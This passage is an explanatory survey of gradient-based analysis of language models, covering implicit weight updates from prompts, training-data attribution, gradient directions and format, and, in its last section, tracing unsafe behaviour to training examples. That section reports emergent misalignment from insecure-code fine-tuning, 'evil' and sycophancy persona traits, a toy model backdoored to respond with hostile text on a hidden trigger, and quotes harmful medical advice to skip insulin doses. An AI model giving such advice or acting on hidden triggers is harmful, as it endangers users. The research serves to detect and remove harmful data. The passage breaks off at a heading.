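An ordinary prompt doesn't change an ordinary model's weights, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows which weight change would have had the same effect. In a transformer block, the attention layer combines information from different tokens and passes a vector for each token to the MLP layer, which processes each vector separately. Context can therefore affect the MLP layer's output for a token only by changing that token's vector.

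Let $a$ be that vector for some token when there is no context, and let $a + d$ be the vector when there is. The first weight matrix of the MLP layer then produces $W(a + d)$ instead of $Wa$. To get the same result without the context, we need a matrix $M$ for which

$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + d), \qquad \text{or} \qquad Ma = Wd$$

One solution is

$$M = \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$, so that multiplying $M$ by $a$ leaves $Wd$. This matrix is an outer product and so has rank 1, like the gradient for a single token. Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest entries overall, as measured by the sum of their squares. It doesn't affect inputs orthogonal to $a$.

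For example, let $W = (1, 1)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$. Without context the output is $Wa = 1$, and with context it is $W(a + d) = 2$. Since $Wd = 1$ and $\|a\|^2 = 1$, the implicit update is $M = (1, 0)$. The new weights are $(2, 1)$, and applying them to the original input $(1, 0)$ gives 2, the same output as with context.

A full transformer block also has a skip connection, through which the attention output bypasses the MLP layer. Dherin and colleagues represent this part of the context's effect as a change to a bias, a constant vector that the block adds at the end. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every token position and to a more accurate description of the normalisation layers in real transformers. They tested this extension only on small models that solve regression problems.

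Many current models have no biases, so they need a different correction, which Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) provide in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In Gemma models, for instance, they change a vector that rescales the MLP layer's output. Their proof covers the designs of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral, including models that send each token through only some of several "expert" MLP layers.

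Goldwaser and colleagues tested the equivalence on Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. They prompted it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights according to the theory, and got the same sentence, token for token. The exact match required either 32-bit arithmetic or a more stable version of the formula. With 16-bit numbers and the original formula, 87.5% of the tokens matched.

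### Whether the implicit update is learning

The mathematics gives little support for the idea, suggested by the term "weight update", that the model learns from its prompt much as it learns from training data. One problem is that the update is different for every token. In the example, suppose a second token has $a = (0, 1)$ and the context again adds $d = (0, 1)$. The correct output with context is 2, but the weights $(2, 1)$ give 1. This token needs the update $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

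A single update of $(1, 1)$ would work for both tokens, but not for a third with $a = (1, 1)$ and the same $d$, where it gives 4 instead of 3. In general, therefore, a fixed update can only approximate a prompt's effect. Dherin and colleagues fitted such an approximation to up to 100 queries in a one-layer model trained on regression problems. The approximation became more accurate on new queries as they fitted it to more. In language models, however, Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the exact update for every generated token. This required first running the model with the full prompt, so the method saves no computation.

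The identity also holds for any weights. The numbers in the example didn't come from training, and Dherin and colleagues note that their result applies even to a network with random initial weights. Such a network can't learn anything useful from a worked problem. The vector $d$, which the attention layer computes, makes a prompt helpful, but the identity takes $d$ as given. The identity also doesn't determine where in the network the change belongs. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that one could in theory put the whole effect of the context into the final layer. They also state that the equivalence does not show that a transformer carries out this algorithm.

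Dherin and colleagues go further and describe the implicit updates as gradient descent. They add the context tokens one at a time and compare successive updates. If $a_i$ is the attention output after $i$ context tokens, the weights change at each step by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = -\frac{1}{\|a\|^2}\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a^\top$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. This is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\|a\|^2$ on the loss $\text{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$, because the gradient of that loss is $\Delta_i$. But one can write any sequence of changes in this form by choosing a suitable linear loss for each step, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. They consider the informative part to be $\Delta_i$ itself, which measures how much one more token of context changes the attention output and is zero if the token makes no difference.

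In a special case the gradient does belong to a recognisable task. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the model's output is the same as the prediction of a linear regression whose coefficient starts at $\omega_0$ and takes one gradient step on half the sum of the pairs' squared errors. If $\omega_0 = 0$, the learning rate is 0.1 and the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step moves the coefficient to 1, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 3. The correct answer is 6, so the step moves the coefficient in the right direction but not far enough. This example shows that a transformer's weights can implement gradient descent, but it doesn't establish that a trained language model's weights do.

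Dherin and colleagues also compared implicit updates with fine-tuning updates in a transformer trained on regression problems. They gave it examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. Test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. With attention, the change from each additional example shrank as the prompt grew. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, an older design that is worse at learning from prompts, the changes did not shrink in the same way.

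These experiments are better evidence about learning than the identity is, because the identity also holds for the recurrent network. But they used models trained for one simple task. In language models, the two routes can have different side effects, as in Sun and colleagues' priming experiments.

### Tracing an output by training on it

Gradient steps at inference can also help to find the training texts behind an output. Most attribution methods compute a gradient for every training text. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the direction with a method called DABGO. They train on the output and measure what this does to the training texts:

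1. Let the model generate a text.
2. Make one copy of the model and take ten gradient steps that lower the loss on the generated text.
3. Make another copy and take ten steps that raise it.
4. Compute the loss of every training text under both copies, and rank the texts by the absolute difference.

The reversal works because a dot product is the same in either order. Let $g_q$ be the gradient on the generated text and $g_z$ the gradient on a training text. DABGO divides each entry of $g_q$ by an estimate of that parameter's curvature, which amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix $F^{-1}$. If the steps add up to a total size of $\eta$ and are small enough, the two copies have the parameters $\theta \mp \eta F^{-1} g_q$, and by the first-order rule

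$$L(z, \theta_{\text{down}}) - L(z, \theta_{\text{up}}) \approx -2\eta\; g_z^\top F^{-1} g_q$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is an influence score with a very simple curvature correction. Stepping in both directions also cancels the second-order terms, which are the same for both copies.

In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model's estimate is 4 and the output to explain is the value 2, on which the gradient is 2. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of 1, the two copies have estimates of 3.8 and 4.2. The loss on the 10 is 19.22 under the first copy and 16.82 under the second, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2.4. The same subtraction gives −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4 for 1, 2 and 3. DABGO ignores the sign, so it ranks the 10 first, even though a training step on the 10 would make the model worse at predicting 2. The ranking therefore mixes texts that made the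 output more likely with texts that made it less likely.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small models with the GPT-2 design, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. They took one training step on the highest-ranked texts and measured the absolute percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

| Method | Wikipedia, top text | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top text | Books, top 10 |
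|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 103.0% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 355.1% |

DABGO did best with ten texts, while a search method did best with one. Using both steps that raise the loss and steps that lower it also helped. For the top three Wikipedia texts, the change was 101.2% with both, 83.4% with only the steps that raise the loss, and 22.5% with only those that lower it.

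The measure favours DABGO because both ignore whether a text makes the output more or less likely. This may also partly explain why TrackStar did little better than random texts on Wikipedia, although Chang and colleagues had found that it raised the probability of correct answers more than BM25 did. Berdoz and colleagues also ran TrackStar without the part of its curvature correction that depends on the queries. In the model trained on books, even a step on one random text changed the probability by 42.9%, so that model is very sensitive to any further training.

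Retraining is a better test. Berdoz and colleagues took four texts generated by the model trained on books, removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for each, and trained again from scratch. The loss on the generated texts was higher when they removed DABGO's selections than when they removed those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This supports DABGO, but four texts are too few to show how often it would outperform the other methods.

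DABGO needs only the loss on each training text, which takes less computation than a gradient. But it must make two passes over the whole training set for every new output, whereas an index of stored gradients can be reused for any number of queries. Berdoz and colleagues consider these passes impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

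## What the directions of gradients show about learned representations

If the gradients of two examples point in the same direction, training on either one changes the parameters in much the same way. Some researchers infer that the model processes both examples similarly, and they use gradients to study how it groups tasks and concepts. This inference is risky because each layer's gradient combines the layer's inputs with errors propagated back from the answer's tokens. Two questions with the answer "B" could therefore have similar gradients even if one is about chemistry and the other about law.

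Gradients measure something other than similarity of meaning. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences by their embeddings, which are vectors that tend to be close for texts with similar meanings, and by their LoRA gradients in Llama 2 7B. The two kinds of similarity correlated poorly. The paper clusters training examples by gradient and treats the clusters as skills, but the gradients could instead reflect the format of the answer, which would also make them correlate poorly with meaning.

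### Learning in a small subspace

An early finding suggested that gradients use only a few directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied image classifiers with ten classes. For a problem with $k$ classes, the Hessian typically has about $k$ eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. The eigenvectors of these $k$ eigenvalues span the "top subspace", in which the loss curves steeply. The share of the gradient $g$ that lies there is

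$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{top}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where $g_{\text{top}}$ is the projection of $g$ onto the top subspace. This share started small and rose close to 1 early in training, even in ResNet-18, which has millions of parameters. The top subspace itself then changed little over hundreds of steps.

A simplified case shows why the number of classes might matter. Suppose a model has a single linear layer and each of two classes consists of one repeated input. Every gradient then combines two outer products, one per input, and the loss is flat in all other directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that if nearly all of the gradient lies in the top subspace, a step along that part alone should lower the loss almost as much as a full step. Learning might therefore happen mostly in a few slowly changing directions.

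In 2024 other researchers tested this argument and got the opposite result. They trained small networks, including a transformer that classified the sentiment of film reviews, until the gradients lay mostly in the top subspace. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in that subspace, but it fell as fast as in ordinary training when they removed that part. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes the same two effects.

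They explained this with a loss shaped like a narrow valley, such as

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1000\,x^2 + y^2)$$

At the point $x = 0.01$, $y = 1$, the gradient is $(10, 1)$, so 99% of its squared length lies along $x$. But $x$ contributes only 0.05 of the 0.55 loss, and reducing the rest requires moving along $y$. Random batches keep pushing $x$ away from the valley floor, so the gradient along $x$ stays large even though steps in that direction make no lasting progress. When the researchers switched to gradients averaged over the whole training set, the alignment with the top subspace disappeared.

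The steep directions still affect whether training is stable. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of the update separately and found that the flat part largely determined how fast the loss fell, while the steep part had little effect on speed. Training with only the flat part from the start often matched the accuracy of ordinary training, but *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* reports that it frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

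Learning may still need relatively few directions, just not the steepest ones. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorted directions by whether training amplifies or shrinks a small change in the initial parameters. A small network learned about as well as usual when confined to roughly 750 directions that training amplifies, or to roughly 1,000 that it shrinks. It made no progress in the directions that training leaves almost unchanged. (The paper calls these last directions the "bulk", a term that others use for the flat directions of the Hessian.)

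The valley also shows how gradient similarity can mislead. The gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, although they have opposite signs in $y$, where most of the remaining loss is. Dividing each entry by the square root of its curvature gives about $(0.32, 1)$ and $(0.32, -1)$, with a cosine of −0.82. The steep directions may be different in a large language model, because it predicts over tens of thousands of tokens rather than ten classes.

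### Reasoning skills or answer formats

LESS is a method for choosing fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. Xia and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, wrote that it "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples of the reasoning a task needs. They based this on reading the selected examples. LESS tended to choose data with similar types of reasoning, while other methods often chose data in the same language or on the same topic.

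But the three benchmarks they used as targets also differ in format. MMLU asks for the letter of an option, TydiQA for a short span of text, and BBH for a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. A method that simply matched formats might therefore appear to match skills. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues varied them independently:

1. They took five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school maths), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code).
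2. They rewrote the questions of each in seven answer formats. Two were binary judgments (True/False and Yes/No), four were choices among options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and one was the data format JSON.
3. For each of the 35 resulting data sets, they computed the gradients of 64 examples. They left out the model's input and output token matrices, so that shared answer tokens could not produce similarity there directly.
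4. They averaged the cosines between the examples of each pair of data sets and corrected the averages for noise.

Noise makes the raw averages hard to compare. In a data set whose gradients vary a great deal from one example to the next, cosines with any other data set will be low. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues assume that each gradient in data set A, scaled to length 1, consists of a shared direction and random noise:

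$$g_i = \sqrt{c_A}\;\mu_A + \sqrt{1 - c_A}\;\eta_i$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit-length shared direction, and the noise $\eta_i$ averages to zero and is independent between examples. Two different examples from A then have an average cosine of $c_A$, which the researchers can measure. An example from A and one from B have an average cosine of $\sqrt{c_A c_B}\,(\mu_A \cdot \mu_B)$, so dividing the measured average by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$ gives the cosine between the two shared directions. For example, if the average cosines are 0.04 within A, 0.09 within B and 0.024 between A and B, the corrected cosine is 0.024/0.06 = 0.4.

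The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between data sets with different tasks but the same class of format. It was about 0 between data sets with the same task but different classes of format, no higher than between data sets that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every training stage tested.

This is strong evidence that format dominates the direction shared by a data set's gradients. It is weaker evidence about individual examples, because the correction treats everything specific to one question as noise, including its subject. Some of what the experiment counts as format may also be skill, because changing the format can change what the model has to do. To answer a maths problem in JSON, the model has to produce the number, while in the True/False version it only has to check a number it is given.

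None of the seven formats contains written reasoning, and the gradients cover only the answer tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether chains of thought that use the same method have similar gradients. That test would be closer to what Xia and colleagues claimed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English question-answering benchmarks, that JSON was the only format in its class, and that they chose the classes by judgment.

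### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also examined the selections that the LESS team had released. For each target, LESS had chosen 13,533 examples from a pool of 270,679. A simple classifier labelled each example by the format of its answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Target | Format of the target's answers | Share of the pool | Over-representation in the selection | Approximate share of the selection |
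|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter of an option | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The selection for each target over-represented that target's own format, but letter answers were so rare in the pool that they were still only about 3% of the selection for MMLU. Length changed more, with long answers falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection for MMLU, going by the published ratio. The cosine does not depend on the size of a gradient, but it can still favor short answers if their gradients point in similar directions.

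The classifier agreed with manual labels on 27 of 30 examples but missed many chains of thought. When Kim and colleagues instead counted every example from the pool's chain-of-thought source as containing a chain of thought, the over-representation for BBH fell from 2.4 to 1.7.

Format and task don't vary independently in this pool, so the selections alone can't show whether LESS was matching format or task. They also don't show that LESS selected poor examples. Kim and colleagues note that training on the right format often improves benchmark scores, and they dispute only the explanation for LESS's success.

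A more direct test changes the wording of the target examples and checks whether the selection changes. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) wrote the same examples in five ways and selected the top 5% of the training data for each version. It measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, only the wording of the instruction changed. The average overlap for LESS with Llama 2 was 22.6%, so two selections of 100 examples would share about 37. Two random selections would overlap by less than 3%, so the examples LESS selected did not depend only on the wording, but rewording the instruction still changed most of them.

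The paper's method, CIGA, aims to reduce this sensitivity and raised the overlap to 49.3%, or about 66 shared examples out of 100. But a higher overlap doesn't prove that CIGA selects examples by content, since a method that ignored the target and always chose the same examples would have an overlap of 100%.

### Gradient Atoms

All of these methods need a target. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, instead looked for patterns in the training gradients without specifying a behaviour beforehand. The model was Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and responses. The method has five steps:

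1. Compute the gradient of each training document, which here has 2.2 million entries.
2. Use EK-FAC to find the directions with the highest curvature, keep 50 for each of the 136 LoRA modules, and divide each component by the square root of its curvature. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale each result to length 1 and search for 500 directions, called atoms, such that every gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.
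4. Take the 20 documents that use an atom most and average the cosines between their original gradients. This average is the atom's coherence.
5. Turn the atom back into a change to the LoRA weights.

For example, the gradient of a document that asks for a list of programming languages might be 0.8 times one atom plus 0.6 times another, with a weight of zero on the other 498. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero. With the penalty Rosser chose, a typical atom appeared in about 100 documents. With a tenth of that penalty, it appeared in about 2,500, and with ten times the penalty, all the weights were zero.

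Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and only five were above 0.5: short factual questions (0.73), grammar correction (0.67), yes/no classification (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting into several categories (0.61). Rosser concludes that atoms capture "task types, not topics", which fits earlier evidence that pretraining documents teach procedures.

Many of these task types also have a typical answer format. Yes/no questions have one-word answers, arithmetic problems have numerical answers, and corrected sentences mostly repeat the prompt. Bulleted and numbered lists had their own atoms. But format can't be the whole explanation, because short factual questions and simple arithmetic both have short answers but ended up in separate atoms. The training data did not vary task and format independently, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

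Rosser then added or subtracted five of the atoms at several strengths and tested each altered model on 100 questions. A program that searches for text patterns counted how often the behaviour appeared. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over all strengths and both directions.

| Atom | Coherence | Original rate | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
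| Blocks of code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is hard to explain as general damage to the model, so the bulleted-list atom does seem to control the behaviour. The low rates are weaker evidence, since a damaged model may also stop saying yes or no, and the yes/no atom did make the model incoherent at high strengths. Four of the five behaviours concern the form of an answer, and Rosser acknowledges that the pattern search measures surface formatting. A better test of whether atoms contain skills would be to steer with the arithmetic or grammar atom and check whether the answers became more or less accurate.

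### Learning one chosen feature

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) starts with a feature that the researcher chooses. The paper applies the method to gender, race and religion. For gender, Drechsel and Herbold hid a pronoun in sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could" and computed one gradient with "she" as the correct answer and another with "he". Subtracting the second gradient from the first removes what they share, such as the effect of the rest of the sentence.

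A very small network then learns to predict this difference from the first gradient alone, through a single number $h$:

$$h = \tanh(w_e \cdot g + b_e), \qquad \text{predicted difference} = h\, w_d + b_d$$

The encoder compresses the gradient to a number between −1 and 1, and the decoder turns that number into a change for every weight. After training, adding a multiple of the decoder's output to the model's weights shifts its behaviour in one direction or the other.

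In seven models, from DistilBERT to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the encoder gave the two classes opposite values. The average correlation between $h$ and the correct class was 0.98 for gender and at least 0.92 for each pair of races or religions. Words unrelated to the feature mostly got values near zero, although the encoder had not been trained on them.

Editing the models worked less well. Drechsel and Herbold ranked methods for reducing bias on a scale where higher is better. For gender, the original models scored 0.17, the edited ones 0.46, and the edited ones combined with an established method 0.88. But models they had edited to be more biased towards one gender also scored better than the originals, at 0.36 and 0.32, so these rankings are only a rough measure. For race, the best-scoring edit lowered a measure of language ability by more than 5 points, and for religion the improvements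 were small.

The high correlation for gender could mean that the encoder learned to recognise gender, or only that it learned to tell the gradient of "she" from that of "he". The same ambiguity applies to the other gradient methods. German articles make it possible to separate a word from its grammatical function, because one article can serve several functions. *Der* is the masculine article in the nominative case and the feminine article in the dative and genitive.

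In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) trained the encoder and decoder on one grammatical change at a time, such as from masculine *der* to feminine *die* in the nominative. They also included examples of all other combinations of gender and case, for which the correct change was zero. An edit that followed the grammar should affect the nominative, and perhaps related masculine forms. In GermanBERT, the actual edit also made *die* slightly more likely in the feminine dative, where *der* is correct.

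The edits for different grammatical changes between the same two articles also affected many of the same weights. The researchers compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. For each pair of articles, the highest overlap between two changes averaged 75–90% across six models, compared with 39% for a control group of changes involving different articles.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on grammatical rules alone and have partly memorized which articles go with which contexts. The overlap could also occur if a model determined gender and case by rule and then used the same weights whenever it had to produce *der*. The side effects are better evidence against a purely rule-based account, but they were tiny because the researchers allowed only edits that preserved 99% of the model's language ability. In the example, the probability of *die* rose by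 0.04 percentage points in the nominative and 0.01 in the dative. The largest model, Llama, showed fewer side effects.

### Gradients compared with other measures of similarity

Gradients are only one way to measure which training examples resemble a query. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve attribution methods. Four used gradients, three used the model's hidden states or attention patterns, two used separate embedding models, and three, including BM25, used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five data sets each and scored 1,000 random training documents per model.

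They measured how similarly two methods arrange the documents relative to each other, how well the methods' scores for a query correlate, and how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents the other will rank higher. By the first and third measures, the gradient methods agreed well with one another but poorly with the other kinds. The third measure was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods of the same kind; guessing would give 50%. The correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible.

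Schoenegger and Roth were surprised that plain gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected version had scores that barely correlated, yet each predicted the other's choice between two documents well. They take this to mean that methods can agree on individual comparisons without agreeing on the whole ranking. There may be a simpler explanation. For each query, their test fits a single weight, which can be negative, so it can either copy a method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore about

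$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If $\tau$ were 0.6 for half the queries and −0.6 for the rest, the average correlation would be zero but the accuracy 80%. A high accuracy may thus hide many reversed rankings, which would matter to anyone who wants to know whether an example helped or harmed.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected documents by hand. Documents with similar gradients often had similar structure or similar kinds of response, even when they shared few words. In one comparison on coding data, the neighbours found by gradients and by BM25 were all bare blocks of code, but only one, a gradient neighbour, helped solve the problem. Refusals of unsafe requests were also neighbours of statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. These observations fit the results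 of Kim and colleagues if "format" includes the type of response as well as its layout.

### Separating content from form

A corrected cosine near zero does not prove that gradients contain no information about the task, because a large format component can hide a small task component. Suppose that the shared gradient directions of four data sets have separate entries for the letter format, the JSON format, maths and history:

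| Data set | Letters | JSON | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with letters | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| History with letters | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maths in JSON | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| History in JSON | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |

The gradients of the two maths data sets have a cosine of only 0.017, which Kim and colleagues would count as zero. But subtracting history from maths gives the same vector in both formats, $(0, 0, 0.4, -0.4)$, so the two differences have a cosine of 1. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same idea when they subtracted the gradient of an incorrect sentence from that of a correct one, and Drechsel and Herbold used it with pronouns. The subtraction works only if the subject and format components add together. If the model solves a maths problem differently when it has options to choose from, the two differences may not match.

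Researchers would then have to show that the remaining task component matters for learning. Kim and colleagues suggest putting all candidate examples into one format before selecting, to see whether the selection follows content more closely and whether fine-tuning improves. A stricter version would also test the fine-tuned model in a format that none of the selected examples used. Its advantage over a model trained on random examples should persist in the new format if the selected examples taught a skill, and mostly disappear if they taught only the format.

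## Tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples

When fine-tuning makes a model less safe, its developers want to find the responsible training examples, remove them and train again. A language model can read the data and flag the cause if it is visible in the text, but often it isn't. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect that became known as emergent misalignment. Ordinary instruction data can weaken safety too. In 2024, He and colleagues found that the most damaging examples in such data contained nothing harmful and were disproportionately lists and maths questions.

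This makes unwanted behaviour hard to attribute to training examples. Each harmless-looking example may contribute so little that noise hides its score. The behaviour is also hard to express as a query, because an influence function starts from the loss on one text, while "evil" or "sycophantic" describes many answers that differ in topic, wording and format.

### A concept as the query

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on the query with a direction inside the model. Let $a(q)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer when the model processes the text $q$, and let $v$ be a vector that stands for a concept. The dot product

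$$f_v(q) = v \cdot a(q)$$

measures how strongly the concept is active. For "evil" and "sycophancy" they used persona vectors, directions that Chen and colleagues had found in 2025 and that seem to control a model's character traits. By the same derivation as for an ordinary influence function, giving a training example $z$ more weight changes the concept's activation at the rate

$$-\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

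A positive value means that training more on $z$ would strengthen the concept. (The paper leaves out the minus sign.) The curvature again comes from EK-FAC.

The method still needs a text $q$, because the gradient depends on how the parameters produce the hidden state for that text. Kowal and colleagues took answers from the fine-tuned model, had a language model judge how strongly each showed the trait, and averaged the gradients of the five that showed it most strongly. Using only the top answer made little difference.

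They also derive two shortcuts that need no parameter gradients. Let $u_z$ be the derivative of the loss on $z$ with respect to the hidden state, and let $J_q$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the two hidden states with respect to the parameters. Without the curvature correction, the score is

$$-v^\top J_q J_z^\top u_z$$

The matrix in the middle, $J_q J_z^\top$, is a neural tangent kernel for the hidden layer. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves $-v \cdot u_z$. The vector $-u_z$ is the direction in which the hidden state would have to move to lower the loss. They approximate it by the difference between the hidden states for the training answer $y$ and for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $p$:

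$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \big(a(p, y) - a(p, y')\big)$$

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score, the vector filter $v \cdot a(p, y)$.

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$. Suppose the training answer to one prompt has the hidden state $(3, 1)$ and the model's own answer has $(2.5, 4)$, while for a second prompt the training answer has $(2, 0)$ and the model's own answer has $(0, 1)$. The vector filter gives 3 and 2, so it ranks the first training answer higher. The projection difference gives 0.5 and 2, which reverses the order. The model's own answer to the first prompt already shows the concept, so the model has little left to learn from that training answer.

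The derivation only weakly supports these shortcuts. Setting the kernel to the identity discards almost everything about how a training step on one text affects another, so the case for them depends on the experiments.

### Where the cheap scores win

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four data sets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each data set was benign. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil or sycophantic the new model's answers were. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

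| Method | What it computes for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | One hidden state | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Two hidden states, after the model writes its own answer | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | A gradient | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | A gradient | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the gradient methods exclude estimating the curvature, so the true gap is larger.

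Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less evil or sycophantic, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every data set. The shortcuts also beat influence functions when the harmful data resembled the behaviour in the test, as the opinions and medical advice did for the evil trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on those two data sets. But on the maths data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Gradients have an advantage here because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its hidden state need not point in the evil direction, even if training on it moves the model that way.

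In response to the paper's revenge query, the model recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, most of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. The groups with the most influence on the loss concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, while those with the most influence on the evil direction concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups in order of their influence on the evil direction also reduced the trait more than removing them in order of their influence on the loss. The comparison of topics covers only this one query.

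The result was different on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions but only 0.8 for evil. The vector filter gave the best result of any method while needing the least compute, although there was little evil to remove.

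A direction can only represent a concept that someone has thought to look for. Kowal and colleagues removed this requirement in a toy test, using a model with 33 million parameters that had been fine-tuned to respond with hostile text to a hidden trigger. They compared its internal features with those of the original model and used the new features as the concepts for ranking the training examples. The ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The method requires the model from before fine-tuning, but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

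None of these experiments includes a language model that simply reads the training data. This is a serious omission, because much of the harmful data is easy to recognise. One of the medical answers suggests that a diabetic skip every third dose of insulin.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

Insecure code is a better test of whether gradients reveal something that reading the examples does not. A reader can recognise the flaws in the code but has no obvious reason to connect them with harmful answers about other subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues collected misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, to test whether the insecure examples' gradients were more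 similar.

| Model | AUC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |

An AUC of 0.5 would mean no connection. The connection is strong in Mistral but weak in Qwen, and in both it appears only after fine-tuning has made the model harmful, so this test could not have warned a developer in advance. The two kinds of gradient could also differ for reasons unrelated to harmful behaviour, because the fine-tuned models had already trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones.

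The signal did not carry over reliably between models. With Mistral's gradients and Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC was still 0.832. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, it was 0.247, which means the secure examples usually scored higher.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

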